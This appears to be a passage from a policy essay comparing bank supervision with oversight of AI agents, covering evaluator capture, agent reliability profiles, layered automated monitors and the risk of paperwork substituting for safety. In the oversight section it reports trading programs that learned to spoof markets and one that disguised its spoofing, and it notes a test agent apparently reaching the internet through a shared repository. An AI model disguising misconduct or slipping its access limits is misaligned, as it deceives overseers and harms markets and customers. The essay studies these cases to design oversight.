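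The usual objection is that people who spend every day in a firm come to see things its way. David Beim, a finance professor whom the New York Fed asked to review its supervision, reported in 2009 that its staff were too deferential to banks. In another example, the OCC had a resident team at Wells Fargo while employees opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for. The OCC found in its own 2017 review that examiners had known of 700 whistleblower complaints in January 2010 and had not established what caused them.

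Kandrac and Schlusche also cite research showing that banks put off fixing problems under a lenient supervisor until a stricter one arrives. So lenience does harm, but supervisory attention still seems to help on average, since the banks that got more supervisory hours in the study by Hirtle and colleagues were safer. That study didn't measure where the examiners sat, so it can't show whether they would have done better working outside the bank.

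Evaluators becoming too close to the staff they evaluate may be a bigger danger at AI companies than at banks. There are only a few leading developers, so rotating evaluators among them would help less than rotating examiners among many banks. The companies also pay far more than the government and want to hire the same people. American law makes senior bank examiners wait a year after leaving their agency before working for a bank they supervised, and AI evaluators would need at least that restriction. The rival bills before Congress, MONITOR and FRONTIER, rely on independent verification organisations instead. If the companies choose and pay the verifiers, a strict verifier risks losing its customer, which could be a worse problem than evaluators being too friendly with staff.

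The draft's other weakness is that most of its measures would start only after 18 months, although the emergency power to halt a model would begin almost immediately. Larkmoor's agent, which is assumed to be updated twelve times a year, would change 18 times before evaluations began.

### Reliability profiles

Government evaluators would test a model, but a hospital or bank also needs to know whether the agent it has built around that model is safe. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard profile for each agent a financial firm uses. Hsu used to run the OCC as acting comptroller. He and two of his co-authors are at MLCommons, the non-profit that sponsors the scheme.

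A profile claims that an agent works reliably within stated limits. For a deployment D, they write the limits as:

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

T is the level of autonomy, from 0 for a tool that only reads or suggests to 4 for one that acts without anyone's approval at the time. O is the setting in which the agent works, including its data and the people it affects. A⁺ and A⁻ are the kinds of action it may and may not take, and C is the set of controls around it. Each part can be tested. For instance, the claim is false if the agent's account permits an action outside A⁺.

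The example profile for a coding agent allows it to read code, run tests, draft changes and submit them for review. The agent may not merge or deploy changes, change access controls or read passwords. The profile lasts for one month, or until the model, the tools or the controls change materially. It excludes customer-facing systems, so Larkmoor would need a separate assessment before its agent worked on standing orders.

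The evidence behind a profile has three levels. At level 1, the firm compiles its documents and settings and runs no tests. At level 2, the firm runs its own tests on the agent, and at level 3, an independent assessor runs them. The firm records separate levels for autonomy, setting, actions and controls, and the lowest of the four is the overall level. For example, an agent with independently tested permissions but untested claims about human approval is at level 1 overall.

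The best part of the proposal is how it handles human approval. An agent that needs approval for every important action has autonomy level 2. If the logs show that people approve almost everything by reflex, the firm must classify the agent as level 3, whatever its settings are. Testers can also insert proposed actions that are wrong but harmless, block them before they take effect, and count how many the reviewers catch. This would expose approvals given without checking, which make the review look more thorough on record than it was.

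Hsu and colleagues have not tested any of this on a real deployment. They first want to find out whether two institutions would describe the same agent in the same words. They also don't know yet which patterns in approval logs show careful review, or which parts of a profile would predict real incidents.

The paper suggests that the method could work outside finance if experts in each field rewrote the list of settings. A hospital could keep most of the kinds of action, such as reading records or deploying software, and replace payments with changes to a patient's treatment. If OpenAI had claimed in a profile that its test agents had no internet access, a test of the shared repository might have disproved the claim. But the tester would have had to think of sending requests through the repository, which apparently had not occurred to OpenAI's own security team.

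The time needed for testing could be a problem. If each of Larkmoor's 40 teams had one agent with a monthly profile, the bank would need 480 profiles a year. At two days of testing each, that is 960 working days a year, or nearly four people working full time. Agents built on one platform could share a profile for the platform's controls, which would save a lot of work, but a fault in those controls would invalidate all their profiles at once.

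### Agents that supervise agents

Software could do some of the checking continuously. *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) proposes four layers of automated oversight for AI in finance. In the first, small programs beside each model would block harmful actions within milliseconds. The firm would run a second layer that combines their reports and can restrict a model across the company. Regulators would run a third, using anonymised data from many firms to look for dangers that no single firm can see, and independent auditors would run the fourth. Some of these programs would follow simple rules and others would be agents.

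Kurshan and colleagues' case study is spoofing, in which a trader places orders it doesn't intend to complete in order to move the price. In earlier simulations, trading programs learned to spoof without instructions to cheat, and one learned to disguise it as legitimate trading. A second program, trained to detect spoofing, eventually forced it to trade honestly. In another simulation, Byrd greatly reduced spoofing by changing how a trading program was trained. Kurshan and colleagues suggest where such detectors would fit into their four layers, but they did not build the layers or run them together, so the simulations support only the detectors.

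A detector for faulty code would also be harder to train than one for spoofing, because spoofing leaves a recognisable pattern of orders and a wrong holiday calculation does not. Outside finance, the regulator's layer would be the hardest to copy. Hospitals could send records of their agents' activity to a central body, but somebody would have to create that body, agree on a format and give it the power to act. The proposal also calls for varied designs and suppliers, so that a single fault or attack does not disable all the layers at once.

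### When documents replace safety

The most serious objection to using banks' methods outside banking is that an organisation can produce excellent documents about an unsafe agent. Staff then spend time on the documents that they could have spent limiting the agent's access, and managers trust the agent more because the file is complete.

Banking's own history supports this. Before the 1983 move, a separate group of examiners read the thrifts' accounts, mostly to check compliance with technical rules. According to Kandrac and Schlusche, these examiners could not judge what a thrift's assets were worth or ask for corrections. The supervisors who resigned were the ones who could visit a thrift, question its management and press its board for changes. The number of examinations also fell sharply after the move, and the published version of the paper (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) attributes the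 extra risk to the loss of supervision and examination together.

Supervisors also need to make sure that the problems they record get fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Supervisors had identified many of the bank's weaknesses but had not made it fix them in time.

Hsu and colleagues offer a partial reply: write each document as a claim that can be disproved. For example, an organisation would claim that reviewers catch at least eight in ten planted errors, which it can test, rather than just state that people review all changes. They expect the tests to find controls that exist on paper but not in the running system, and permissions broader than the policy allows. The reply is convincing for levels 2 and 3, but level 1 is still paperwork. Since level 1 is the cheapest, many organisations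 would probably stop there unless a supervisor or customer asked for more.

It makes sense for an organisation with few specialists to limit the agent first and document it afterwards. A hospital with nobody to run these tests can still refuse its coding agent an account with access to live medication records. It should then check that the block works, which takes a few minutes and doesn't require a profile.
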